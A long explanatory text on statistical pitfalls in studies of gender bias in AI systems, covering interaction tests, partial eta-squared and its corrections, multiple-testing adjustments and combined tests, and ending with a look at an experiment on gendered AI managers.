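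The meaning of a nonsignificant interaction also depends on how plausible the interaction was beforehand. Schweizer and Köppel report an analysis of replication projects in which only 8 of 41 interactions held up, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They suspect that low power is one reason and that many of the interactions were never likely to be real, for instance when researchers added gender as a routine control variable. A nonsignificant interaction of that kind may well reflect a true zero, but mainly because the effect was implausible to begin with. An interaction between gender and job type is more plausible, because stereotypes about which jobs suit women give a specific reason to expect one.

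Having each person rate both the male and the female version of an assistant increases power and costs less than recruiting thousands of people. A rater's generosity or harshness affects both ratings, so it cancels out when we subtract one from the other. In Henson's simulation of this design, with different people in the two levels of the other factor, the interaction had the same power as the repeated factor and more than the unrepeated one. Sommet and colleagues estimate that such mixed designs increase power by 75% with the same sample size.

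Readers of regression tables should check how the analysts coded the variables. Many analysts code men as 0 and women as 1, and one job as 0 and the other as 1. If the model includes an interaction, the gender coefficient is then the gap in the job coded 0, not the average gap. A nonsignificant gender coefficient therefore describes only that job, which is half the data. In Gelman's simulations, this coding also raised the coefficient's standard error by about 40%.

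### Significant for one group but not for the other

Researchers often skip the interaction test and analyse each group separately. They might report that a hiring tool is biased for mechanics (p = .01) but fair for nurses (p = .32). This wrongly treats the nonsignificant result as evidence of no bias, and the difference between the p-values as evidence that bias differs between the jobs.

Gelman explained the problem in 2005 in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, and he and Hal Stern published an article on it the next year. In his example, one experiment gives an estimate of 25 and another gives 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first estimate is clearly significant and the second clearly is not. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. The difference is only 1.1 standard errors from zero,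 so the data give little reason to think the two effects differ.

The problem also occurs with results far from the significance threshold. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares p-values of .005 and .2 from two identical experiments. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and the second no evidence, yet the difference between the estimates is only 1.08 times its standard error, for a p-value of about .28.

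*Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles said that an effect differed between the sexes. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and inferred a difference because the effect was significant in one sex but not the other. Only 48 had compared the sexes directly and found the difference stated in the title. An earlier survey of biology articles, *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* (Garcia-Sifuentes and Maney, 2021), found that researchers had tested for interactions with sex in only 27 of the 92 articles whose design called for such a test. When Brookes and colleagues simulated trials with no difference between subgroups, separate tests wrongly suggested a difference in 7% to 66% of cases, compared with the expected 5% for the interaction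 test.

Separate tests can also miss a real difference, as Olivier and colleagues note. Suppose the hiring tool's observed gap is −0.25 for mechanics and +0.25 for nurses, with 100 women and 100 men per job. Each gap has a p-value of about .08, so separate tests would find no significant bias in either job. But the difference between the gaps is 0.5 (standard error 0.2, p = .013).

*Best practices to promote rigor and reproducibility*, a 2023 guide by Rich-Edwards and Maney, recommends testing the interaction regardless of the study's power and reporting the interaction's size along with its p-value. For a study of gender and AI, that means reporting the gender gap in each condition and the difference between the gaps, each with its confidence interval.

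## What partial eta-squared does and does not show

Partial eta-squared (ηp²) measures the size of an effect, which the p-value does not, so the small value that authors often report beside a nonsignificant gender effect adds some information. How much it adds depends on the sample, the design and how people use the scores.

### The calculation

Partial eta-squared is the effect's sum of squares divided by the sum of the effect's and the error's sums of squares:

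ηp² = SS(effect) / (SS(effect) + SS(error))

In the invented study of 50 essays, the sum of squares for gender was 4.5. The error sum of squares adds up the squared distances between each essay's score and its group's average, which gives 48 × 1.5² = 108. Partial eta-squared is therefore 4.5 / (4.5 + 108) = .04, meaning that gender accounts for 4% of the variation in these 50 scores.

Since F comes from the same sums of squares, readers can also calculate partial eta-squared from F and its two degrees of freedom:

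ηp² = F × df1 / (F × df1 + df2)

For the essays, F(1, 48) = 2.00 gives 2 / 50 = .04 again.

The shortcut also works on a published table. Hossain and colleagues had the neutral and stereotyping models each write 800 career plans on their own, for a total of 1,600. They report F(1, 1596) = 438.89 for the gender of the person described, so partial eta-squared is 438.89 / (438.89 + 1596) = .216, which matches their table. Their sums of squares, 13.081 for gender and 47.567 for error, give the same value.

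The word "partial" means that the denominator leaves out variation due to the study's other factors. The same table gives .143 for the type of instructions and .181 for the interaction. Together with the value for gender, these add up to .54, although the whole analysis explains only 40% of the variation, because each is a share of a different total. Ordinary eta-squared, which divides by the total for the whole study, is .165 for gender.

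### What chance alone produces

Partial eta-squared tends to be too high. Even if a grader treats men and women alike, the two averages in a sample will differ a little by chance, and the formula counts that difference as an effect. If there is no true effect, the sums of squares for the effect and the error are on average proportional to their degrees of freedom. The expected value of partial eta-squared is then

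df1 / (df1 + df2)

When gender has no effect, partial eta-squared still averages 1/49, or about .02, for 50 essays in two groups, and 1/19, or about .05, for 20 essays. By the usual labels, which come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, .01 is a small effect, .06 is medium and .14 is large. The average for 20 essays is therefore close to a medium effect, even though there is no real effect.

Lakens (2015), in *Why you should use omega squared*, simulated studies with four groups and a true eta-squared of .0099. With up to 70 people per group, eta-squared overestimated the effect, on average, by more than its true size, although Lakens had described this bias as typically small two years earlier. Abeykoonge (2026), in *Investigating Confidence Intervals for Effect Sizes in One-Way ANOVA*, simulated three groups and also found substantial overestimation, especially in small samples and when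 the true effect was zero.

This upward bias partly supports the claim that there is no effect. With 50 essays, chance alone would produce a value above .01 on average, so the best single estimate of the true gender effect is roughly zero. But an estimate from 50 essays can be far from the true value.

Hartgerink and colleagues paired the degrees of freedom of real psychology tests with random p-values between .05 and 1 to calculate the effect sizes that nonsignificant results would show if no true effects existed. The nonsignificant effects reported in journals were larger than these calculated effects.

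### Two corrections

Epsilon-squared and omega-squared both subtract the amount that chance is expected to contribute to the effect's sum of squares. This amount is the effect's degrees of freedom times MS(error), which is the error sum of squares divided by the error degrees of freedom.

ε² = (SS(effect) − df1 × MS(error)) / SS(total)

ω² = (SS(effect) − df1 × MS(error)) / (SS(total) + MS(error))

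For the essays, MS(error) is 2.25, so epsilon-squared is 2.25 / 112.5 = .020 and omega-squared is 2.25 / 114.75 = .0196. Each is half the uncorrected value. Kroes and Finley (2023), in *Demystifying Omega Squared*, also give a version of partial omega-squared that needs only F, df1 and the total sample size N, provided that each person or essay appears in only one condition:

ωp² = df1 × (F − 1) / (df1 × (F − 1) + N)

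*Is Omega Squared Less Biased?* (Okada, 2013) compared the three measures on a million simulated data sets per condition. Epsilon-squared had the least bias, and omega-squared had the smallest typical error. Using either one matters much more than which one a researcher picks, but few researchers use either. When Kroes and Finley searched a psychology database for publications from 2019 and 2020, they found 454 that mentioned a form of eta-squared and 18 that mentioned a form of omega-squared. They partly blame SPSS, a popular statistics program, which did not offer omega-squared until 2020 and then only for the simplest design.

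Both corrected measures are negative when F is below 1. Kroes and Finley advise authors to report the negative value and state that there is no effect. They are right about reporting the value, but stating that there is no effect repeats the mistake of treating a nonsignificant result as proof. With 25 essays per group and a true bias of d = 0.3, omega-squared will be negative about 45% of the time.

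### The interval, and why it is usually 90%

A confidence interval for partial eta-squared uses the noncentral F distribution, which describes the values F takes across studies when a true effect exists. The larger the true effect, the further this distribution lies to the right of the ordinary F distribution. The parameter λ (lambda) measures this shift and equals N × d² / 4 for two equal groups.

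Software finds the limits by trying different values of λ. The upper limit is the λ at which an F no larger than the observed one would occur 5% of the time. The lower limit is the λ at which an F at least as large as the observed one would occur 5% of the time, or zero if such an F would occur more often than that even at λ = 0. Dividing each λ by λ + N converts it to a share of variation.

For the essay study, the lower limit is zero because an F of 2.0 or more occurs 16% of the time with no effect. The upper limit for λ is about 9.4, which gives a partial eta-squared of 9.4 / 59.4 = .16. The interval around the apparently modest .04 therefore runs from 0 to .16, and its upper limit is above Cohen's threshold for a large effect.

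These limits leave out 5% on each side, so they form a 90% interval. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains that the F test counts only large values against the null hypothesis. A 90% interval therefore excludes zero exactly when the F test is significant at the .05 level, whereas a 95% interval may include zero when p is .03. Campbell and Lakens, in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, base an equivalence test on the same calculation as the upper limit.

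In Abeykoonge's simulations, the intervals were less reliable with small samples and skewed data, and many AI scores are skewed because they bunch near the top of their scale. Kroes and Finley found no agreed way to calculate an interval for omega-squared when the same people rate several versions.

### "Not significant, and only .01"

A nonsignificant gender effect with a partial eta-squared of only .01 implies a small study, so it does not support the usual conclusion that there is no bias. In a comparison of two equal groups, a partial eta-squared of exactly .01 is nonsignificant only if the study has fewer than about 385 people. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power takes roughly twice as many.

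With 380 people, the 90% interval around a partial eta-squared of .01 runs from 0 to .033, which allows a gender gap of up to d = 0.37. With 50 people, it runs from 0 to .10, which allows a gap of up to d = 0.66.

Suppose, though, that .01 is exactly right. The formula for two equal groups is

d = 2 × √(ηp² / (1 − ηp²))

which gives d = 0.20. If an AI tool scores job applications and the employer interviews everyone above a cut-off, this gap changes who gets an interview. Assume that scores follow a normal distribution with the same spread for both genders, and that men average 0.2 standard deviations more than women. If 10% of men pass the cut-off, it lies 1.28 standard deviations above the men's average and 1.48 above the women's, so 6.9% of women pass. The ratio of the two rates is 0.69. The four-fifths rule, a US guideline for selection procedures, flags ratios below 0.80.

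| Partial eta-squared | d | Women who pass if 50% of men pass | Women who pass if 10% of men pass | Women who pass if 1% of men pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .0025 | 0.10 | 46% (ratio 0.92) | 8.4% (0.84) | 0.76% (0.76) |
| .01 | 0.20 | 42% (0.84) | 6.9% (0.69) | 0.57% (0.57) |
| .06 | 0.51 | 31% (0.61) | 3.7% (0.37) | 0.23% (0.23) |

A given gap between men's and women's scores has a larger effect on the ratio of their pass rates when the employer is more selective. At an overall pass rate of 10%, the ratio falls below 0.80 once partial eta-squared exceeds about .004, which would round to .00 in many results tables.

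A given gap between men and women accounts for less of the total variation when one group is much smaller than the other, so the same partial eta-squared corresponds to a larger d. If only 10% of applicants are women, a partial eta-squared of .01 corresponds to d = 0.33. When 10% of men pass, 5.3% of women do, a ratio of 0.53. This matters for jobs that few women apply for, where an employer might worry most about bias.

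These ratios show bias only if the men and women are equally well qualified. They also matter only where there is a cut-off, as in hiring, and not for a gap of d = 0.2 in how much volunteers like a voice assistant.

### What Cohen meant by "small"

Cohen warned about using his effect size labels, and Lakens wrote in 2013 that the only reason to use them is that a finding is too new to compare with anything else. Lakens also cites Olejnik and Algina's argument that Cohen developed the labels for comparisons between unrestricted populations, such as men and women. The labels therefore fit a plain comparison of the two genders fairly well, but not designs with repeated ratings or with extra variables that account for some of the noise.

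Cohen's labels describe the size of a gap relative to the spread of scores, and "small" does not mean negligible. Lakens gives the example of an intervention that reliably reduces suicide with an effect of only d = 0.1. Kroes and Finley add that a large effect may be so obvious that nobody needs a study to find it.

Research on gender bias often treats small effects as important. Shanks, Coles and Yeo (2024), in *A re-evaluation of gender bias in receptiveness to scientific evidence*, tested whether men rate research on gender bias less favourably than women do. They planned one experiment to detect an effect size of d = 0.3, which they considered likely to matter in practice. For two equal groups, that is a partial eta-squared of about .022, well below Cohen's benchmark for a medium effect.

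They also illustrated an earlier study's effect of d = 0.37 with a hiring example. If a male interviewer would offer jobs to 7 of 14 candidates, they wrote, a female interviewer whose standard differed by that much would offer jobs to 8, and they called this difference consequential. The difference is larger than they stated, because a shift of 0.37 standard deviations raises a 50% success rate to about 64%, or 9 of 14 candidates. The partial eta-squared for d = 0.37 is .033.

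*Competent and compassionate, but not leading?*, a 2026 survey of how the German public sees nurses, uses the labels more carefully. It reports partial eta-squared with a warning about its bias and chooses each label based on where the whole confidence interval lies relative to Cohen's thresholds. By that standard, the essay study's interval of 0 to .16 would not justify any single label.

### Direction and raw size

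Partial eta-squared does not show which group scored higher, because squaring removes the sign of the difference. If one study finds that a grader favours women by 0.6 points and another finds that it favours men by 0.6 points, both can report a partial eta-squared of .04. A reader who sees ten studies with a value of .01 cannot tell whether the gaps cancel out or all ten favour men. The online guide *Effect Sizes for ANOVAs* recommends d for comparisons of two groups partly because it shows the direction.

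Partial eta-squared also does not show how large the gap is in points on the marking scale. Suppose a language model marks one essay out of ten, 200 times with a man's name on it and 200 times with a woman's name. The average marks differ by 0.05 points, and the standard deviation within each set is also 0.05 points. Then d = 1 and partial eta-squared is .20, a large effect by Cohen's labels, but a gap of 0.05 points would rarely change a grade.

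Now suppose a panel of human teachers marks the same essay, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a gap of 0.5 points, which gives a partial eta-squared of .01. The teachers' gap is ten times as large as the model's, but their partial eta-squared is a twentieth of the model's, so a school that compared the two values would worry more about the model than about the teachers.

### The influence of the design

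The same ratings can give very different values of partial eta-squared depending on whether the same people rated everything. Lakens's 2013 paper has ten ratings for each of two films, with averages of 8.7 and 7.7. The sum of squares for the difference between the films is 5.0. If 20 different people gave the ratings, the error sum of squares is 14.2, and partial eta-squared is 5.0 / 19.2 = .26. If the same ten people rated both films, the analysis removes differences in how generously they rate, which account for about 12.2 of the 14.2. The error sum of squares falls to 2.0, and partial eta-squared rises to 5.0 / 7.0 = .71.

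Generalized eta-squared, which Olejnik and Algina proposed, puts the differences between people back into the denominator. It is .26 for the films in both designs, so readers can compare it across studies. The denominator also includes variation due to characteristics that researchers measure but do not control, such as the raters' own gender, but not variation due to the other conditions they set up.

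In experiments where each volunteer rates both a male and a female version of an AI system, a partial eta-squared of .01 corresponds to a gap of only about d = 0.08, rather than 0.2, if the two ratings correlate at .7. In such studies, a small value is stronger evidence that the gap is small than the pass-rate table suggests, provided that the interval is also narrow.

Generalized eta-squared does not help when a study averages over very different conditions. For the language model's 1,600 plans, it equals partial eta-squared because the researchers manipulated both factors. The value of .216 combines a gender effect of .003 under neutral instructions with one of .48 under instructions to stereotype, so it does not describe the model under either set of instructions.

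The students' own essays show how much the choice of conditions affects partial eta-squared. Hossain and colleagues report a value of .147 for the gender of the person described, and conclude that who the students wrote about mattered more than which kind of help they had. But one of the three groups had help from the model designed to stereotype. The published averages and standard deviations for the other two groups alone give a partial eta-squared of about .05.

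## Testing many outcomes at once

Many AI evaluation studies measure several outcomes. Volunteers may rate how competent, warm and trustworthy an assistant seems, and an AI grader may mark an essay's argument, style and spelling separately. When a study runs many tests for gender effects, some results will probably be significant by chance, and the usual corrections for this make real effects harder to detect. Several nonsignificant results can also look like stronger evidence of no bias than they are.

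### Counting the tests

Suppose volunteers rate an AI assistant on six outcomes, the same number as in the AI manager study in the next section. The researchers vary the assistant's gender, the type of task, and whether the assistant explains its answers. For each outcome, the analysis of variance gives seven tests: three main effects, three interactions between pairs of factors, and one interaction among all three. Four of the seven involve gender. Six outcomes give 42 tests, 24 of which involve gender.

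If no true effect exists, the chance of at least one false positive in m independent tests, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate, is

1 − .95^m

If the tests are independent and each uses a .05 significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 26% for six tests and 71% for 24. Ratings from the same volunteers are not independent, which lowers this chance. For six outcomes, it is about 21% if every pair has a correlation of .5.

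Researchers seldom correct for the number of tests they run. Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden multiplicity in exploratory multiway ANOVA*, looked at every 2010 article in six leading psychology journals. Almost half of the 819 articles used an analysis of variance with several factors, and only about 1% of those made a correction. Mental health trials do better, but according to *The analysis and reporting of multiple outcomes in mental health trials*, only 7 of 29 trials that stated several primary outcomes made a correction.

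A study that runs 24 gender tests at the .05 level will have 1.2 significant results on average if there are no true effects. A single significant interaction with p = .03 is therefore weak evidence of bias and may well be due to chance. The other 23 results are not evidence of no bias, because each has the power problems described earlier. The number of significant results is more informative than any one of them. If the tests were independent, four or more would be significant by chance only about 3% of the time. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) suggests reporting how many significant results to expect, with an interval that allows for correlations between outcomes.

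### What a correction costs

The best-known correction, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For six outcomes the threshold becomes .05 / 6 = .0083, and an estimate must be 2.64 standard errors from zero to be significant, up from 1.96. By the power formula given earlier, if a study had 80% power at the .05 threshold, the true effect is 2.80 standard errors from zero. That is 0.16 standard errors above the new cut-off, so power falls to about 57%.

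| Tests in the correction | Chance of at least one false positive without it | Threshold with it | Power with it, if 80% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | .05 | 80% |
| 6 (gender main effects) | 26% | .0083 | 57% |
| 24 (all tests involving gender) | 71% | .0021 | 39% |
| 42 (all tests) | 88% | .0012 | 33% |

The false-positive column assumes independent tests. Simulations in *Guidelines for Multiple Testing in Impact Evaluations* (2008), from the US education department's research institute (IES), gave similar losses in power, which fell from 80% to 59% with 5 tests, 41% with 20 and 31% with 50.

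Correcting for multiple outcomes leaves very little power in a study that had low power to begin with. In the essay study, correcting for six outcomes cuts the power to detect a bias of d = 0.3 from 18% to about 5%, which is how often an uncorrected test gives a significant result when there is no bias.

Other corrections lose less power. The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with .05 / m, the next with .05 / (m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. It controls the family-wise error rate as strictly as Bonferroni and never finds fewer effects.

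The Benjamini–Hochberg correction controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It also sorts the p-values, but compares the one in position j with .05 × j / m. The largest p-value that meets its threshold is significant, and so is every smaller one.

Cramer and colleagues give an invented example with gender and ethnicity as factors and a depression score as the outcome. The p-values are .0195 for the interaction, .0288 for ethnicity and .0329 for gender.

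| Effect | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender × ethnicity | .0195 | .0167 | .0167 |
| Ethnicity | .0288 | .0250 | .0333 |
| Gender | .0329 | .0500 | .0500 |

Under Holm, the smallest p-value misses its threshold, so testing stops and nothing is significant. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the largest p-value meets its threshold, so all three effects are significant. The same data can therefore support "no significant gender effect" or "a significant gender effect". Cramer and colleagues also point out that, oddly, the gender effect would have been significant under Holm with the same p-value of .0329 if the other two p-values had been .01.

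In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated 20,000 studies that each compared two groups of 100 pupils on 20 independent outcomes. Three of the outcomes had a real effect of 0.4 standard deviations.

| Rule | Chance of at least one false positive | Share of significant results that were false | Real effects found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 58% | 22% | 2.43 |
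| Bonferroni | 4% | 2% | 1.27 |
| Holm | 5% | 2% | 1.29 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 11% | 4% | 1.54 |

Even the most lenient of these corrections missed about half of the real effects. In IES's simulations, the power of the Benjamini–Hochberg correction rose from 55% when a fifth of the effects were real to 74% when four-fifths were. It is therefore better at detecting a bias that affects most outcomes than one that affects one or two.

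### Whom a correction protects

A correction for multiple tests lowers the risk of wrongly concluding that a system is biased, but raises the risk of missing a real bias. "No gender effect survived correction" is therefore weaker evidence of no bias than "no gender effect was significant before correction", although it sounds more rigorous.

*Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026), an article from Spotify's experimentation team, explains when testing several outcomes requires a correction for multiple testing. The team releases a product change if at least one "success" metric improves and every "guardrail" metric passes a test showing that the change did no unacceptable harm. Each extra success metric adds another chance of a false win, so the threshold for those metrics needs correcting. An extra guardrail only makes the change harder to release, so guardrails need no correction.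 A claim that an AI system is unbiased on all six outcomes is like the guardrail requirement, because researchers have to show that the gap is small on every outcome. They can test each outcome at the ordinary threshold, but they need enough power to pass all six tests. A nonsignificant result on each outcome does not show that the gaps are small.

Correcting for multiple outcomes widens the confidence intervals. The 95% interval for the original essay gap of 0.6 points ran from −0.25 to +1.45. With a Bonferroni correction for six outcomes, it runs from about −0.57 to +1.77, so the data are compatible with larger biases in either direction. Reporting corrected p-values with uncorrected intervals hides this.

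The size of the correction also depends on which tests the researchers include. They can correct over all 42 tests if they want a null result, or treat a single outcome as the only one that matters if they want a finding. Stating the planned tests before collecting data removes most of this freedom. In *Multiple Inference and Gender Differences in the Effects of Early Intervention*, Anderson (2008) reanalyses preschool programmes that measured many outcomes in girls and boys. He recommends declaring the set of tests, then either merging the measures or reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. In a study of AI bias, the uncorrected values matter more to readers worried about missed effects.

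### Six nonsignificant results in a row

Suppose an AI grader marks each of the 50 essays on six qualities and favours women by d = 0.3 on every quality. As before, each test misses this bias 82% of the time. If the six marks are independent, all six results are nonsignificant 30% of the time (.82⁶) despite this bias.

If the six tests are independent, an unbiased grader would get nonsignificant results on all of them 74% of the time. If half of all graders are unbiased and the other half have this bias on every mark, six nonsignificant results raise the probability of no bias from 50% to 71%, while a single one raises it to 54%.

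Marks for the same essay are rarely independent, though. A well-argued essay tends to get a good mark for style too. If the men's essays in a sample happen to be unusually strong, they narrow the gap on all six marks and can hide the bias in all of them.

| Correlation between the marks | At least one false positive, if there is no bias | All six nonsignificant, if there is bias on every mark | Probability of no bias after six nonsignificant results |
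|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 30% | 71% |
| .5 | 21% | 51% | 61% |
| 1 | 5% | 82% | 54% |

Published simulations also show that the chance of detecting at least one real effect falls as the outcomes become more correlated. In Schultzberg's simulations, all eight metrics had a real effect of 0.05 standard deviations. Without any correction, the chance of detecting at least one effect was 83.5% when the metrics were independent and 30% when their correlation was .95. Vickerstaff, Omar and Ambler (2019), in *Methods to adjust for multiple comparisons*, simulated clinical trials with real effects on two outcomes and some missing data. With a Bonferroni correction, the share of trials that detected neither effect rose from 16% to 26% as the correlation between the outcomes rose from 0 to .8.

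The calculation for the six marks also assumes that any bias would affect all of them. If it would affect only one, such as the mark for style, the nonsignificant results on the other five provide no evidence about it, and the probability of no bias is 54%, the same as if the researchers had tested only style.

### Combining the outcomes

Testing each outcome separately can miss a pattern across them. Suppose the grader's six marks favour women by 0.45, 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.20 standard deviations. The smallest p-value is .12, so a paper could correctly report no significant gender effect on any mark, even though all six favour women.

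If the grader were unbiased and the marks independent, all six gender gaps would point the same way only 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3% of the time. With a correlation of .5 between the marks, this would happen 29% of the time. A shared direction is therefore a reason to look further, but it is strong evidence of bias only if the marks are nearly uncorrelated.

A composite score uses the sizes of the gaps as well as their direction. The researchers put each mark on a common scale, reverse any where a high value is bad, and average the six for each essay. If the marks are independent, averaging cancels much of the noise, and the average gap of 0.30 has a p-value of .01. If their correlation is .5, averaging cancels less of the noise, and the p-value is .17.

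A composite can also hide bias. If volunteers rate a female assistant as warmer and a male one as more competent, the two gaps cancel in the average, just as opposite gaps in two jobs cancel in a main effect. Researchers who use a composite should choose it in advance and also report each gap with its interval.

A multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) avoids that cancellation by testing whether any weighted combination of the outcomes differs between women and men. Its null hypothesis is therefore that every gap is zero. The test loses power because it has to allow for all the combinations that could have differed by chance. The table shows the power of each method for 25 essays per group and six marks, each with a bias of 0.3 standard deviations.

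| Pattern of bias | One mark alone | Composite | MANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six marks favour women, correlation 0 | 18% | 72% | 39% |
| All six marks favour women, correlation .5 | 18% | 27% | 13% |
| Three favour women and three favour men, correlation .5 | 18% | 5% | over 70% |

When every mark favours women and the marks are correlated, MANOVA has less power than a test of one mark. In that case, a nonsignificant MANOVA is very weak evidence against a general preference for one gender, the most obvious kind of bias. Even a significant MANOVA does not show which marks differ or in which direction.

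Some researchers run the MANOVA first and test the individual outcomes only if it is significant. IES criticises the same routine when the first step is an overall F-test, as do Cramer and colleagues. The routine controls false positives only if every true effect is zero. If gender affects one outcome, the overall test will often be significant, and the other outcomes are then tested with no protection against the extra false positives from running several tests. The routine can also hide bias, because a nonsignificant overall test ends the analysis before anyone looks at the gender gap on each outcome.

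A multilevel model estimates a gap for each outcome using the data from all of them. For the grader, it would analyse the 300 marks at once and estimate the average gender gap, how much the gap varies from one mark to another, and how much each essay's general quality raises or lowers all of its marks. It pulls the estimate for each outcome towards the average, and pulls noisier estimates further. The gap of 0.45 would shrink towards 0.30, because it probably exceeds the others partly by chance.

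The model needs the term for each essay because, without it, the analysis treats 300 marks on 50 essays as marks on 300 different essays. The p-value for the average gap can then drop from about .17 to about .01 with no new data. Six outcomes give only a rough estimate of how much the gap varies from one outcome to another, so the model is better at estimating the average gap than at ruling out an unusually large gap on one outcome.

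### Fisher's test for a set of nonsignificant results

Hartgerink and colleagues used another way of combining results to reach their finding that two in three articles showed signs of a false negative. They adapted a method that Fisher had introduced for combining the p-values of several studies. The test first stretches the nonsignificant p-values, which lie between .05 and 1, to cover the range from 0 to 1:

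p* = (p − .05) / .95

It then adds up their logarithms for the k results in the set:

χ² = −2 × Σ ln(p*)

If there are no true effects and the results are independent, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom, so it averages 2k. P-values just above .05 make it larger. Hartgerink and colleagues counted a set as containing at least one false negative if the test's own p-value was below .10.

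For the grader's six marks, the statistic is 17.5 with 12 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of .13 even if we treat the marks as independent. The test does not provide enough evidence of a false negative, partly because it ignores the direction of the gaps.

Fisher's test is more useful for large sets of results. In Hartgerink and colleagues' simulations, it had a 21% chance of detecting a small effect (a correlation of .1) from one nonsignificant result in a study of 62 people, and an 85% chance from 25 such results.

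Researchers applied a test for false negatives to 223,082 test results that software had extracted from articles published between 1985 and 2013. Of these results, 54,595 (24.5%) were nonsignificant. Of the 14,765 articles, 10,425 had at least one nonsignificant result, and the test found evidence of at least one false negative in 66.7% of those, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The share ranged from 49.4% in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* to 81.3% in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, largely because articles in some journals report more nonsignificant results, which gives the test more power.

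Among articles with only one nonsignificant result, the share was 57.7%. With a single result, the test is significant when the p-value is below .145, so more than half of these results lay between .05 and .145. Real effects would cause such a cluster, but so would authors who fully report results that just miss significance and leave out less interesting ones. Hartgerink and colleagues mention the reporting of "marginally significant" results as a possible reason the share was higher in the 1980s than in 2013.

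The gender analysis used a smaller sample that the researchers checked by hand. They searched for words such as "gender" and "female" near each reported result and found 27,523 candidates. They read these in random order until they had 90 significant and 90 nonsignificant gender results from 180 different articles. Authors rarely said what they had expected to find. After exclusions, 87 of the nonsignificant results had no stated expectation and three had one.

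For these 87 results, the statistic was χ²(174) = 324.4, p < .001. If all 87 true gender effects were zero, the statistic would average 174 and typically vary by about 19 in either direction, so chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 324.4.

The result shows that at least one of the 87 true effects was probably not zero, but not how many were. In the same article, Hartgerink and colleagues applied the test to 63 nonsignificant results from a large project that repeated published psychology experiments. The test was significant, but the data were consistent with any number of small true effects from none to all 63.

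The software could also read only results in the standard format. Authors often summarise the least interesting gender tests in a phrase such as "all ps > .20", which the software would miss. Leaving out these high p-values makes the remaining ones look too low, so the test would give some evidence of false negatives even if none existed. This could explain part of the statistic for gender, but probably not all of it, because the statistic is so large.

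Many of these gender effects may also reflect real differences in behaviour between men and women, so they are evidence that researchers miss gender effects, but not that they miss bias.

### Why Fisher's test needs independent p-values

The 87 gender results came from different articles, so it is reasonable to treat them as independent. Results within a single article often come from the same participants. Hartgerink and colleagues found almost no resemblance among nonsignificant p-values from the same article (an intraclass correlation of .001). But that figure is an average over all kinds of tests in an article, so it does not justify applying the method to one gender effect measured on six closely related ratings.

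Correlation between outcomes leaves the average of Fisher's statistic at 2k but changes its variance, which is 4k when the p-values are independent. As *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* explains, the variance for correlated p-values is 4k plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of terms. Positively correlated outcomes therefore give extreme values too often. In the extreme case of six identical results, a test meant to give false alarms 10% of the time would give them 21% of the time.

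In *Accuracy Evaluation of the Unified P-Value from Combining Correlated P-Values*, Alves and Yu (2014) found in simulations that methods assuming independence can be inaccurate even when the p-values are only weakly correlated. A weighted version of Morton Brown's correction performed best in their comparison. It rescales the chi-squared distribution to match the larger variance, which requires an estimate of the correlations between outcomes. Alternatively, researchers can shuffle the gender labels among the essays thousands of times, keeping each essay's six marks together, and recalculate the statistic each time. The resulting values show how large the statistic gets by chance with the correlations intact.

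## Experiments in which people rate AI presented as male or female

Some researchers present the same AI to volunteers as male or female, chosen at random, and compare the ratings. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a true gender effect is bias in the people rating the AI, not in the AI.

*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two such experiments, which differed mainly in how they presented the AI. Gender had no significant effect in the first, and the researchers concluded that it mattered only in the second.

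### An AI manager in words and in faces

Across the two experiments, 2,505 participants played the same online game. Each player first looked alone for a robber among five cartoon suspects, then tried again in a team of three. An AI manager supposedly judged the team and gave its best player an extra £0.50, but the winner was chosen at random. Players then rated, from 0 to 10, the manager's fairness, trustworthiness, competence, suitability as a leader and suitability as a teammate, as well as their own willingness to work with such a manager again.

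The design had 12 groups (3 × 2 × 2), which varied the manager's gender (female, male or unspecified), the manager's apparent competence (high or lower), and whether the player won the award. In the text experiment, 1,157 people read a one-sentence description of the manager. Only the pronouns indicated gender. The highly competent manager took on challenges confidently, and the less competent one tended to give in to opposition.

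In the second experiment, 1,348 people saw a face and no description. The faces were made with a method called reverse correlation. First, 152 other volunteers looked at pairs of blurry versions of one face and picked the version that better matched a phrase such as "high-competence female". Averaging their choices then gave one composite face per phrase.

Han and colleagues expected people who lost an award to judge female managers more harshly, and expected signs of competence to reduce this effect. In both experiments, winning the award had by far the largest effect on ratings (partial eta-squared .046 to .084). In the text experiment, the competence description had a significant effect on four of the six outcomes (partial eta-squared .006 to .014). Gender had no significant effect (all p-values above .10), and no interaction was significant. They wrote that there was "no evidence of gender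 bias".

With faces, gender had a significant effect on trust (F(2, 1333) = 4.16, p = .016, partial eta-squared = .006) and on perceived competence (F = 6.23, p = .002, partial eta-squared = .009). Players rated feminine faces above masculine ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The researchers concluded that faces trigger gender stereotypes that text does not.

The study by Han and colleagues is better than most in this field. They preregistered both experiments, recruited far more people than usual, had 226 separate raters check the faces, published their data and reported a result that contradicted their hypothesis. They also reported a sensitivity analysis, which few authors do.

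### What the text experiment could detect

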